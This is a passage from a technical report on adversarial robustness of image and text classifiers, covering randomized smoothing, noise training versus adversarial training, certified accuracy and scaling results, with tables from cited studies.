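Ilyas and colleagues also expect added noise to disrupt non-robust features more than robust ones, so that training on noise would make a network rely on them less. This depends on the norm. In the weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker with an L-infinity limit can easily reverse the 10,000 weak features but can hardly change the strong one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 does more harm to the strong feature. It lowers the accuracy of a classifier that reads only that feature from 95% to 81%, while one that averages the weak features is still right 98.3% of the time. In the L2 norm, reversing the strong feature takes a change of about 1, whereas cancelling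 the average signal of the weak ones takes a change of 3. Noise penalises features that are fragile in the L2 norm, which need not be the ones that an L-infinity attack exploits.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise robustness does yield a guarantee if we change the classifier. Randomized smoothing takes any network, called the base network, and builds a new classifier that returns the base network's most common answer over Gaussian-noised copies of the input. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best one possible. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

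R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the vote. With only two classes, or if we cautiously give all the remaining probability to the runner-up, this becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If 99% of noisy copies agree at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The two-class proof looks for the base network that would make the vote easiest to overturn.

1. Fix a perturbation δ. The noisy copies of the original image form a Gaussian cloud, and those of the perturbed image form an identical cloud shifted by δ.
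2. The base network errs on 1% of the first cloud. An adversary who could design the network would place those errors where the shift raises their probability most.
3. The shift raises the probability of a point more the further that point lies in the direction of δ. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its errors on the far side, 2.33σ from the original image.
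4. Moving the cloud by δ brings its centre closer to that boundary. The correct answer keeps a majority until the centre reaches the boundary, which happens when the length of δ is 2.33σ.

At σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.5 can lower the agreement from 99% to 91% at worst, and an attack of length 1 can lower it to 63% at worst. An attack must have a length of at least 1.16 to change the majority vote.

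Ford and colleagues use the same formula to give the distance at which an error exists when the boundary is flat. Here it gives a distance within which the vote's answer cannot change, whatever the shape of the base network's boundary. If the base network is linear, the vote always agrees with it, and the certified radius is exactly the distance to its boundary.

Smoothing with heavier noise also avoids the untestable error rate. Certifying a distance of 1 at σ = 0.1 would require errors rarer than 10⁻²³. At σ = 0.5, it requires 97.7% agreement, which a few thousand noisy copies are enough to establish. The difficulty is then that the base network has to recognise images under much heavier noise.

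### Why the guarantee does not cover the base network

The base classifier may still have errors right next to the image. In the ruled square from the start of this report, errors on 100 thin lines cover 0.1% of the area, and no point is more than 0.005 from one. Away from the edges, a vote with σ = 0.03 gets 99.9% agreement, which certifies a radius of 0.09. That is 18 times the greatest distance from any point to an error. The vote is safe because the lines are thin, but tiny changes to the input still fool the base classifier. The certificate therefore doesn't protect a network that is deployed without the vote.

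A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that is confidently wrong about an image can be certified to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier is both correct and certified at a given radius.

The guarantee uses the L2 norm because Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the overlap between the two noise clouds depends only on the L2 distance between their centres. Cohen and colleagues proved that no radius larger than R can be guaranteed without knowing more about the base network, because every perturbation longer than R would change the answer for some base network with the same vote shares.

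An L2 guarantee gives only weak protection against attacks that change every pixel by a small amount. A radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to 5 brightness steps per value on CIFAR-10, short of the usual limit of 8. On ImageNet, it covers less than one step per value. Other kinds of noise suit other norms. For example, some researchers use uniform or Laplace noise to certify robustness in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

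### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting without a certificate is much faster, at 0.15 seconds for 100 copies, but with so few copies the classifier declined to answer on 12% of images.

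Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, we can infer only that the true share is at least 99.993%, which certifies a radius of at most 3.8σ. An attacker can also exploit the sampling with a perturbation slightly shorter than the true radius, which can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier often abstains.

The biggest drawback is lower accuracy, because the base network must classify very noisy images. These are the original ImageNet results for the best noise level at each radius.

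| L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1 is enough to change 100 pixel values by 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 by 8.

The theorem applies to any base network, but it is of little use unless that network classifies noisy images well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) collects results for uniform noise on CIFAR-10, in which a base network trained with noise certified 69.8% of images at an L1 radius of 0.5, while one trained only on clean images certified 10.2%, about what guessing would achieve.

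### Does random sampling need exponentially many draws?

Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random noise are inefficient in high dimensions, because they may need exponentially many samples to find a single error. Yet randomized smoothing, which also uses random noise, works with 100,000 samples. Both results are correct, because they involve noise of different lengths and use the samples for different purposes.

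The exponential bound holds when the total length of the noise stays fixed as the dimension d grows. Smoothing instead fixes σ, the noise per pixel value, so the total length grows like √d, as Sutton and colleagues note for Gaussian noise. The chance of crossing a flat boundary then does not depend on the dimension.

If an ImageNet photograph is at distance 0.5 from a flat decision boundary, random noise of length 5, ten times that distance, pushes it across with a probability below 10⁻³²⁸. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194 and pushes it across 16% of the time.

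Smoothing also gives a correct certificate with the shorter noise. Noise of length 5 corresponds to σ = 0.013. Sampling finds no errors at that level, but 100,000 agreeing copies would certify a radius of only 0.05, well short of the boundary.

Smoothing also does not require finding the base network's adversarial examples. It only requires showing that the network's errors on noisy copies of the input are rare enough to be outvoted. Sutton and colleagues are right that random noise is a poor way to search for adversarial examples, and a network that passes such a search has no certificate unless the majority vote over noisy copies replaces its single prediction.

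### Certified accuracy by 2026

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary network. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, up from 49% in the original work.

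Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser in this method estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They searched for the noise that caused the most damaging estimation errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

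Better denoising does not always produce better certificates. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) started from a classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy and found that extra denoising steps added their own randomness. Averaging over five denoised versions of each noisy copy, instead of using one, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

Other researchers have reduced the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each input. It certifies images nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates its predictions on held-out images. The resulting radii are correct with high probability over images like those used for calibration, which is a weaker guarantee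 than testing each image separately would give.

The main alternative to smoothing is a Lipschitz-bounded network, which needs no noise. Such a network has a known limit L on how fast its scores can change as the input moves. If the top score leads the runner-up by a margin m, no perturbation with an L2 norm below m/(L√2) can change the answer. One pass through the network gives this certificate, with no sampling and no chance of error. Smoothing also produces a Lipschitz-bounded function, since Φ⁻¹(p_A) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

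In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz-bounded networks to billions of parameters. It improves on earlier certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8% at a radius of 1, which is common in smoothing research, and by 3% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

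## What does training on noise achieve against gradient attacks, compared with adversarial training?

Training on random noise makes image networks somewhat harder to fool, but usually much less so than adversarial training. Noise training nearly solved the problem in one artificial task, where training data were almost unlimited and the attacks were tiny compared with the noise.

### The 2014 control experiment

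Goodfellow and colleagues made the first direct comparison on MNIST. They trained one network on an equal mixture of clean digits and FGSM examples, recomputing the FGSM examples as the weights changed. They trained two control networks on digits with added random noise of the same maximum size, then tested every network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

| Training | Error rate on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
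| Clean digits only | 89.4% |
| Each pixel raised or lowered by ε at random | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% |

The noise in the second row differs from FGSM only in its pattern of signs, yet it gave almost no protection.

Noise with random signs almost never resembles an attack. Suppose a linear score has 784 weights of equal size. To do half as much damage as FGSM, a random pattern must agree with the FGSM pattern on three-quarters of the pixels. The chance of that is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴, so such a pattern will never appear in training.

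Noise is also as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so its effects largely cancel in the average that training minimises. For an image exactly on the boundary of the linear CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, an attack moves the score by 0.96, which raises the logistic loss by about 0.59. Random signs typically move the score by 0.017 and raise the average loss by about 0.00004, roughly 16,000 times less than the attack. This small rise occurs only because the loss curve bends slightly.

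Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for hard examples among the noisy copies of an image. They also tried penalising the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer, which limits how much an attack can change a linear score. Even a small penalty left the network with more than 5% error on its training data. Such a penalty keeps pushing the weights down, whereas the extra loss from adversarial examples fades once the network classifies them confidently.

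### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Ford and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with a wider range of tests. One network was trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, a practice called Gaussian augmentation, and another was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on a standard set of image corruptions, averaged over five levels of severity except in the last row.

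| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types tested | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Noise (mean of three types) | 58.5% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| Blur (mean of five types) | 74.6% | 76.5% | 81.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| Reduced contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 19.4% | 55.3% |

The two methods have almost equal overall scores but help with different corruptions. Both make a network much worse on fog and low contrast, probably because they teach it to ignore faint patterns, and fog or low contrast makes the whole picture faint. Heavier noise made this worse. A network trained with σ = 0.4 scored 41.5% on reduced contrast and 74.7% overall, which is below the ordinary network's score.

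Under PGD attacks, Gaussian augmentation improved robustness moderately, and adversarial training improved it more. Ford and colleagues also found that adversarial training moved the nearest error farther from the image than Gaussian augmentation did, although Gaussian augmentation did more to raise the noise level at which a network began to fail.

Noise training can also fit one kind of noise too closely. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when the researchers added the noise in memory. On the public version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, but at the highest noise level, compression alone cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%.

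A network trained on noisy images still struggles with the same level of noise on new images. With σ = 0.15, a large CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. The network had learned to recognise particular training images through noise, but had not memorised the noise itself, which was different at every presentation. Much of that ability did not carry over to other images.

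This shortfall limits how much protection noise training can give. With a flat boundary, an image withstands every perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 only if the network misclassifies fewer than 0.05% of the image's noisy copies at σ = 0.15. The network above misclassified 22.5% of noisy test copies. Some images will have far lower error rates than that average, but many must be well above 0.05%.

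### Heavier noise on two-class problems

Sutton and colleagues concluded that noise training gives little protection against attacks and greatly reduces accuracy. They retrained networks for nine of their two-class CIFAR-10 problems with uniform noise added to every pixel value, then tested them without noise. These are the medians over the nine problems on test images.

| Range of training noise | Clean accuracy | Attackable, of those classified correctly | Average L2 norm of a successful attack |
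|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.83 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 94.75% | 95.30% | 0.59 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 88.80% | 97.98% | 0.77 |
| −1 to 1 | 84.00% | 97.13% | 1.05 |

Training on noise raised the share of attackable images, and light noise even shortened the average attack. Noise drawn from a ball instead of a cube, with about the same L2 norm, gave similar results.

These figures conflict less with those of Ford and colleagues than they appear to. The attack could use an L2 norm of up to 5, nearly three times that of a full step at 8/255, so a network could become robust to attacks of ordinary size without reducing the share of attackable images. The average attack length is more sensitive, but it covers only images that the network still classifies correctly. As Sutton and colleagues point out, the images nearest the boundary drop out as accuracy falls, which raises the average even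 if the network is no harder to fool. The increase from 0.83 to 1.05 is therefore weak evidence of better robustness. The largest noise was also extreme, since it could turn a black pixel white.

### A task where noise training works

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) reports a much better result on an artificial task. Each image is a 60 × 60 drawing of a curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curves and computes the labels, so the researchers could train a ResNet-34 on 66 million different images with no labelling mistakes.

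The ordinary network classified 98.75% of test images correctly, but PGD attacks with an L2 norm of 0.15 cut this to 12.86%. After training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08, the network scored 92.84% under the same attack. Most remaining errors were on curves that nearly or barely crossed, which people also find difficult.

Kindermans and Staats attribute this to adversarial examples lying outside the range of images that the program can draw. To test the idea, they attacked the ordinary network by changing the curve instead of the pixels, recomputing the true label each time. The most effective such attack left accuracy at 94.8%. Training with noise adds examples from the area around each drawing, where the pixel attacks take place.

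The conditions were unusually favourable to noise training. An attack with an L2 norm of 0.15 changes the pixels of these drawings by a root-mean-square average of about 0.6 brightness steps, and the training noise had 32 times that norm. If the boundary is flat, an image withstands the attack as long as no more than 3% of its noisy copies are misclassified, a far easier target than the 0.05% in the CIFAR-10 example.

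The amount of data also mattered. An ordinary network trained on about 33,000 images instead of 66 million reached only 89.35% clean accuracy. When Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiment at 120 × 120 pixels, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52% for the same change per pixel, although clean accuracy without noise training rose. They expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still have adversarial examples, though noise training would help somewhat more.

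### Randomness at test time

Many proposed defences add randomness when the network classifies an image, for example by adding noise to the pixels or randomly resizing the image. Unlike randomized smoothing, these defences come with no proof of robustness. An attacker who computes a gradient from one random draw gets a direction suited to that draw, but the defence then classifies the image using a different draw. The attack often fails, so the network looks robust even if a small perturbation would fool it on almost every draw.

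An attacker can overcome random noise in the gradient by attacking the average loss over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation. At each PGD step, the attacker computes the gradient for several random draws and follows their mean. If the gradient from a single draw consists of a useful part of length 1 and random error of length 10, its cosine similarity with the useful direction is about 0.1. Averaging 100 draws reduces the error to length 1 and raises the cosine similarity to about 0.7.

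Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this method on randomised defences. For defences that hid the gradient with a step such as rounding, they ran the step as usual but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and presented as robust to attackers with full access to the network, seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. A network defended by random resizing had 0% accuracy under attack.

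Randomness can still help if the network has also trained with it. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to each image and then applied a bilateral filter, which smooths it while keeping sharp edges, in both training and testing. They theorise that noise disrupts attacks that rely on thin regions of error, like the lines in the ruled square, while filtering disrupts attacks that rely on errors far from the image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small network without adversarial training, with attacks limited to about 8/255.

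| Processing | Clean images | Standard attack | Attack that averages over the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter only | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise only | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

Averaging over the noise removed about half of the apparent robustness. The remaining robustness is well above zero, though a stronger attack might lower it further.

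Stalder and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training. For one large network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 64.40% to 73.08%, or to 70.9% when AutoAttack averaged over the noise. Their best network scored 74.32% and 73.00%, respectively. They suspect that the filter hides some of the gradient, because part of the benefit disappeared under an attack they designed to get around the filter. The remaining benefit suggests that noise and filtering can add a few percentage points of accuracy to adversarial training but cannot replace it.

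In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) recorded how attacks changed the activity of one layer in a small network for Fashion-MNIST. They then added noise to that layer, making it strongest in the directions in which attacks had moved the activity most, and retrained the later layers. This addresses the weakness in the 2014 experiment, where the noise was spread evenly over all directions and hardly ever pointed in a harmful one.

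With noise in the second layer and attacks of size 0.10, accuracy was 54% for structured noise and 26% for unstructured noise of the same total strength. In the first layer, structured noise had no advantage, with 49% accuracy against 50% for unstructured noise. Noise modelled on the layer's response to ordinary Gaussian noise in the image worked about as well as noise modelled on attacks, so part of the benefit may come from matching the noise to the directions in which the network is generally sensitive. The absolute scores mean little unless the attack averages over the noise, because Stalder and colleagues' scores fell considerably when it did.

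### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), the worst-case loss defined earlier. Mądry and colleagues treat this as two nested problems. The inner problem, which is the attack, is to find the δ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to train the network as usual on the perturbed images. The procedure for each batch of images is as follows.

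1. Hold the weights fixed and run several steps of PGD on each image.
2. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, with the original labels.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss over the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed.
4. Update the weights, discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch.

Danskin's theorem justifies step 3, even though changing the weights also changes the best perturbation. At a maximum, small shifts in δ have almost no effect on the loss, so the gradient of the loss at the best perturbation is also the gradient of the maximum loss. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so in practice the update is approximate too.

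Seven steps of PGD take seven gradient computations, and the weight update takes one more, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. FGSM would need only two gradient computations, but a network can learn to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. If the loss surface bends sharply near each image, a single gradient step fails to find the damaging perturbations that still exist. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes FGSM-trained networks that resisted attacks computed from their own gradients better than attacks transferred from other networks. Taking a random step before the gradient step got around this defence.

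The 2014 results show signs of the same problem. The FGSM-trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM examples computed on the ordinary network, but 17.9% of those computed on itself. An attack that uses the network's own gradient should normally cause more errors, so the 17.9% probably understates how easy that network was to fool.

Adversarial training lowers the worst loss over perturbations up to a given size. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this worst loss is an upper bound on the average loss under noise up to the same size, so adversarial training also brings some robustness to noise.

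### Why robustness generalises poorly

A network can learn to resist attacks on its training images and still be easy to fool on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found this on CIFAR-10 and proved that it can be unavoidable in a simple model.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values. The signal is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, multiplied by the label, and every value also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results to get the weights of a linear classifier.

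With one training example, this classifier gets about 99.99% of new inputs right, but an attack that changes each value by 0.5 fools it almost every time. With 25 examples, it withstands nearly all such attacks. The weights learned from a single example are mostly noise, and the effects of that noise mostly cancel on new inputs, but not under an attack. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in the weights to a fifth.

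Schmidt and colleagues proved that, if the noise grows suitably with the input dimension d, every learning algorithm needs more examples for robustness than for accuracy as d grows. One example is enough for high accuracy at any d, but the number needed for robustness grows at least in proportion to √d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Long adversarial training can also reduce robustness on test images. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD on test images peaked at 56.8%, soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robustness on the training images kept improving. Stopping early avoids much of this loss. In ordinary training, clean accuracy rarely falls this much.

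More training images help, and most of the extra images for CIFAR-10 now come from image generators. According to Stalder and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million generated images, 10,000 times as many as in the original training set.

Network size may set another limit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. Take n training examples in d dimensions, each with a length of about 1, and let L be the most that the network's output can change per unit of distance. If the network has p parameters and fits the labels more closely than their noise allows a true rule to, then L must be at least about

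√(nd/p).

The proof uses concentration of measure. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value at almost every input. The chance that one such function matches the random part of n labels is therefore tiny, roughly exp(−nd/L²). A family of networks with p parameters contains only about exp(p) different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

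Fitting the labels of n training examples takes about n parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, more than four times the number of parameters in a WideResNet-28-10. This comparison is rough because the theorem leaves constants unspecified and real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit. Enlarging an ordinary network makes such a fit possible, but the theorem does not imply that training will find it.

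### The best robust networks and their cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard scored with AutoAttack, shows the progress of adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 networks with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust network for each test as of July 2026. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy across all networks for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

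| Images and attack limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary classifier | Average cost for the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

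In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. Scores have risen a lot since then, but progress may have slowed, because the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. All four leaders use MeanSparse, which is applied after training and suppresses small variations in a network's features. Stalder and colleagues report 74.32% for CIFAR-10, which is higher than the 73.71% of the best network without such processing but lower than the overall leader's score.

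Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary classifier overstates how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness, because that classifier usually has a different design and may have seen more data. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer but still imperfect, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks trained on extra images, which raises their clean accuracy and hides some of the loss. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, as in the weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, and part may come from having too few images, but Bunzel's averages cannot separate the two.

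### Perturbations outside the training limit

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation it uses. A guarantee under one norm implies little about robustness under another. For example, a network that withstood every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value would have no guarantee against a change of 9/255 to a single value, which has an L2 norm of only 0.035. Accuracy falls on fog and low contrast for a similar reason, since both change many pixels by much more than the training limit.

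In Stalder and colleagues' tests on small networks, a fast form of adversarial training protected well against most attacks but left only 20.9% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten RobustBench networks under L1 and L2 attacks as well as the L-infinity attacks used to rank them, and concludes that a score based on one norm hides worst-case failures.

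## Has the gap closed in larger models, and does it appear outside image classification?

Larger image models tolerate natural and random changes better than smaller ones, but there is little evidence that they resist gradient attacks without adversarial training. Text classifiers and Go programs with excellent average performance also fail on inputs found by deliberately searching for their failures. Most of the text and Go experiments lack a matched test with random changes, so they support the image result about generalisation but not the one about noise robustness.

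### Natural and random changes to images

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image and image-text models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their changes to the photographs included random shifts in colour and brightness, overlaid geometric patterns, and standard corruptions such as noise and blur. They measured each model's failure rate, which is the share of images it classified correctly before the change but wrongly after it.

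The average failure rate was close to 50% for a ResNet-50 and 10.3% for the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels on 142 million curated images. Across the 36 models, the failure rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. But larger models usually train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in parameters still lowered the failure rate by 12.5 points, while the same increase in data lowered it by only 0.5 points. Data quality may matter more than quantity, since the best SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images as DINOv2 and came close to its failure rate but did not match it.

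This kind of robustness can be narrow. In the same experiments, ResNet-50 networks trained on pictures with a geometric overlay were robust to new shapes and rotations of the overlay, but not to new colours.

Zimmerli and colleagues call these changes attacks, but they did not compute any of them from a model's gradients. Their results mostly concern robustness to noise and similar natural changes. They leave gradient attacks to future work, so their scaling trends cannot show whether the gap has narrowed or widened.

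### Gradient attacks on larger image models

A small test in Gupta and Passerone (2025), *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, suggests that size alone does not close the gap. They attacked ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with 198 million parameters, nearly eight times as many as a ResNet-50. The model classified every clean image in a ten-class subset of ImageNet correctly, but its accuracy fell to 89.4% under FGSM and 8.4% under PGD.

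The perturbation limit was an L-infinity norm of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, more than six times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Random noise of that size can also do damage, as it did to the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 described earlier. Gupta and Passerone report no noise test, but their FGSM result partly substitutes for one, because random-sign noise of the same size would normally do less harm than FGSM. ConvNeXt-L's accuracy would therefore probably have stayed above 89% under such noise, far higher than under PGD.

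ImageBind maps images, text, sound and other data into one shared space. Perturbations computed on a ConvNeXt network reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on ImageBind's output from 100% to 74.8%. This looks like transfer between networks of different designs, but some of the loss could come from ordinary degradation of the pictures, since there was no comparison with random noise of the same size.

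*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about images, on clean images and on images altered with PGD. It finds that their accuracy declines in different ways. However, such models may lack the noise robustness that makes the gap striking in classifiers, since even weak noise often changed their answers in the experiments described earlier.

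To measure how the gap changes with model size, researchers would need to test a series of models that differ mainly in size and have had no adversarial training, using noise and strong attacks of matched norms. The high scores on RobustBench can't show this trend because they depend on adversarial training. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, yet its class regions extend in nearly as many dimensions as those of an ordinary classifier, so its example gives no reason to expect that more data alone will help.

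### Image-text models and the wording of captions

Image-text models also take text as input, and its wording can affect their accuracy. CLIP turns an image and each candidate caption into vectors and picks the caption whose vector is nearest to the image's. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) report in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that such models can lose more than 6% of their accuracy when the caption template changes, for example from "a photo of a dog" to "photograph of the dog".

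Chowers and colleagues trace part of this fragility to a wide separation between the image vectors and the caption vectors. A separation that is the same for every caption adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it does not affect which caption is nearest. But if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves each caption vector, each squared distance changes by a random amount with a typical size of 2σ times the distance between image and caption, plus a term that is nearly equal for all captions. A wider separation therefore makes it easier for noise to reorder the captions. For many models, they greatly improved robustness by moving one set of vectors towards the other after training, without reducing clean accuracy.

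Here too, as in boundary tilting, accuracy does not determine robustness. But this evidence concerns noise and rewording, and does not measure how much a gradient attack would have to change the image's pixels to succeed.

### Why gradients are only a guide for text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. Backpropagation can compute how the loss would change if a vector moved slightly. But an attacker who can only edit the text cannot make such small changes, because replacing one token with another makes the vector jump to one of a fixed set of points.

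If the gradient at a token's vector e is g, replacing the token with one whose vector is e′ changes the loss by approximately g·(e′ − e). This approximation is reliable only when e′ is close to e, which it may not be. The gradient can therefore suggest promising replacements, but the attacker has to run the model to check whether one works. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to fill ten positions, far too many to try. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a combinatorial search and notes that the stones on a Go board pose the same problem.

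A rough model shows how far the linear argument applies to text. Suppose an attacker adds ten tokens to a text, their effects on the score add up, and the effects of the 50,000 possible tokens follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten random tokens typically change the score by √10, or about 3. The best of 1,280 random sets changes it by about 10 in the harmful direction, and using the most harmful token in every position changes it by about 42. Small effects that all point the same way still produce a larger total change than random ones, but the advantage depends on the number of positions and the choice of tokens, not on the square root of an input dimension. Tokens also interact in real models, so these figures are only illustrative.

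Text has no direct equivalent of an invisible perturbation. Ten added tokens are easy to see, and replacing a single word can change what a sentence means, so researchers have to check that the true label has stayed the same.

### Random and gradient-guided changes to text

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of adding random text and gradient-guided text to the inputs of text classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters. The six tasks included recognising spam and judging whether a film review was positive. Two of the tasks were constructed so that the added text could not change the true label, and the researchers checked a sample by hand for the others.

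Even the smallest model classified 98% of the spam test emails correctly, so larger models had little room to improve on clean accuracy. Robustness varied far more. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Larger models were also not consistently more robust to random additions, unlike the image models, whose tolerance of corruption improved fairly steadily with size.

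Howe and colleagues let the random search try up to 1,280 additions per text. On three tasks, the gradient-guided search evaluated the same number of candidates, so the comparison is fairly even. But, as in Sutton and colleagues' image experiments, a text counts as a failure if any random try succeeds, which makes random changes look more harmful than they are. The average error rate over random additions would be a true counterpart to noise robustness, and ordinary typing mistakes would need a separate test.

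The training results match the 2014 control experiment on MNIST more closely. Training on random additions reduced the gradient-guided attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped larger models less. Training on gradient-guided additions reduced the rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks within five rounds. Random examples evidently gave the models some protection, but much less than examples computed against the model.

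The protection also had limits similar to those of adversarial training on images. Models trained against attacks that add text to the end of an input did not reliably withstand attacks that add it to the beginning, whatever the model's size. When attackers and defenders both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often at every model size tested. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

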